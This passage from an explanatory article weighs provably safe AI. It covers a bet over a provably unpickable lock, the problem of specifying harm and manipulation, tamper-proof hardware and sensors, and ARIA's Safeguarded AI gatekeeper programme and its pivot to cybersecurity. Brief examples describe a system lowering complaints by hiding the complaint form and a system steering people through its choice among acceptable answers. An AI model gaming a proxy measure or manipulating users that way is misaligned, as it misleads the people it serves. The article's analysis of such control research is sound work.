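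Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration and offered to bet against one. The bet concerns a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it, one of the possible projects discussed in *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024). A co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if nobody has produced such a design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock. If no credible attempt takes place, each side gives half its stake to charity. Neither side has won yet. The co-author needs only about a 9% chance of success to break even, and so may have accepted the bet without expecting to win.

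The disagreement about the lock is factual, as is the one about whether a sound model of viral infection can still let useful drugs through. Other disagreements are about which tasks matter. Supporters concede that the method does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, or problems that depend on what individual people do. They would use it for electricity grids, supply chains and critical software, and argue that secure infrastructure leaves a hostile AI system fewer ways to cause damage. Hatfield-Dodds replies that explicit software will not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using general systems and will have to deal with their risks by other means. He also argues that restricting AI to verified tools would not last, because a short program that repeatedly gets the next action from a tool and carries it out turns the tool into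 an agent. The two sides could therefore agree that a grid controller is provably safe and still disagree about how much safer it makes the world.

### Defining harm and manipulation

Even a perfect world model would not settle what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. The rule could instead forbid advice that the system believes to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights. People also disagree about whether some advice is harmful.

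One way to make the idea more precise is to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Under such a rule, a death that no treatment could have prevented would not count against a medical system. But the rule still needs a list of harmful outcomes, and "doing nothing" is a poor baseline for a system that controls a patient's ventilator.

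A simpler measure can be used in place of harm, but it may stop reflecting harm once a capable system tries to satisfy it. For example, a system can lower the number of complaints by making the complaint form hard to find.

"Does not manipulate people" is harder still. Banning false statements would still allow a misleading choice of true ones, and banning changes to people's decisions would also rule out good advice. A specification could require that people make the same decisions they would make if fully informed, but checking this takes a model of how they think. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible reactions without predicting which will occur. But if that set includes every reaction a person might have, some reaction to almost any message leads to harm, so a chatbot could be proved safe only if it said nothing.

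Supporters have proposed a way to limit manipulation without defining it. The system must prove that its answer is the only correct one. It can then choose only between giving that answer and declining, so each reply carries at most one bit of influence. The specification for `largest` allows only one answer, but most useful requests allow many. If 1,024 delivery schedules are acceptable, the choice among them carries ten bits, and a system that answers thousands of requests makes many such choices.

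Physical safety is often easier to specify for a whole system than for its parts. For example, the requirement that a car hit nobody can be stated without mathematically defining which images show pedestrians. But the proof still needs an assumption about how often the sensors miss a person. If a camera and a radar each miss one person in a thousand, and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same person one time in a million. The real rate would be higher if something affected both sensors at once.

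### Is this the machine that the proof describes?

The fifth objection is that a proof about a DNA synthesiser covers only its design, and a buyer cannot see whether the actual machine follows that design. It may have a manufacturing defect or a hidden circuit. Somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet can inspect even less. Critics conclude that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

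Cryptography can tie a certificate to one exact program, but supporters accept that the user still has to trust the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest protecting the hardware with sensors for temperature, pressure, electric fields and other signs of tampering, and erasing the secret keys if the sensors detect an attack. Ideally, a proof would show that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but Tegmark and Omohundro list this as an open problem. They also warn that an attacker could trigger the protection to disable the machine.

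Sensors that supply the world model's data need the same protection. If someone warms the car's thermometer on an icy road, the monitor will keep using the wrong model. Tegmark and Omohundro also list provably valid sensors among the unsolved problems. Ammann describes another open challenge, which is giving a recipient good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in question.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

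The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to put these ideas into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and started in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. ARIA originally planned to build what it called a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. ARIA wanted to demonstrate this in at least one narrow domain. It also hoped, according to Ammann, to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

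The programme had three strands, covering mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. In November 2025 ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million, and put the money into the tools instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the programme needed without a dedicated team, and that he would probably not have selected any of the applicants.

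ARIA then cancelled the second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original aim was to show a way of deploying AI with much less risk than general access through a chat interface. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and ARIA believes the pace of progress has proved that assumption false. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the paper, took over as director.

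Ammann's new thesis of May 2026 adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, first by having AI agents produce verified software at a scale people could not manage alone. Cybersecurity is urgent because AI also helps attackers. Verified helicopter software from DARPA's HACMS programme had already withstood attack. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now often communicate over the open internet.

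The published results on physical systems are preliminary. ARIA highlights a project on medicine supply, whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. The team is working with companies on AI tools, but ARIA reports no system in operation with the guarantee the programme originally promised. In cybersecurity, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* invites teams to build components with machine-checked security proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each component. ARIA has not yet announced the winners of its earlier call for such projects.

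This history is weak evidence that physical guarantees are impossible. ARIA cancelled the second round before its teams could succeed or fail, citing the speed of AI progress and the prospects for agreement rather than an unworkable world model. But the programme has not supplied the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds asked for, and it has moved towards software, where people already knew how to write specifications. It runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether AI-assisted proof will have advanced far enough beyond cybersecurity by then to justify another call for applications.
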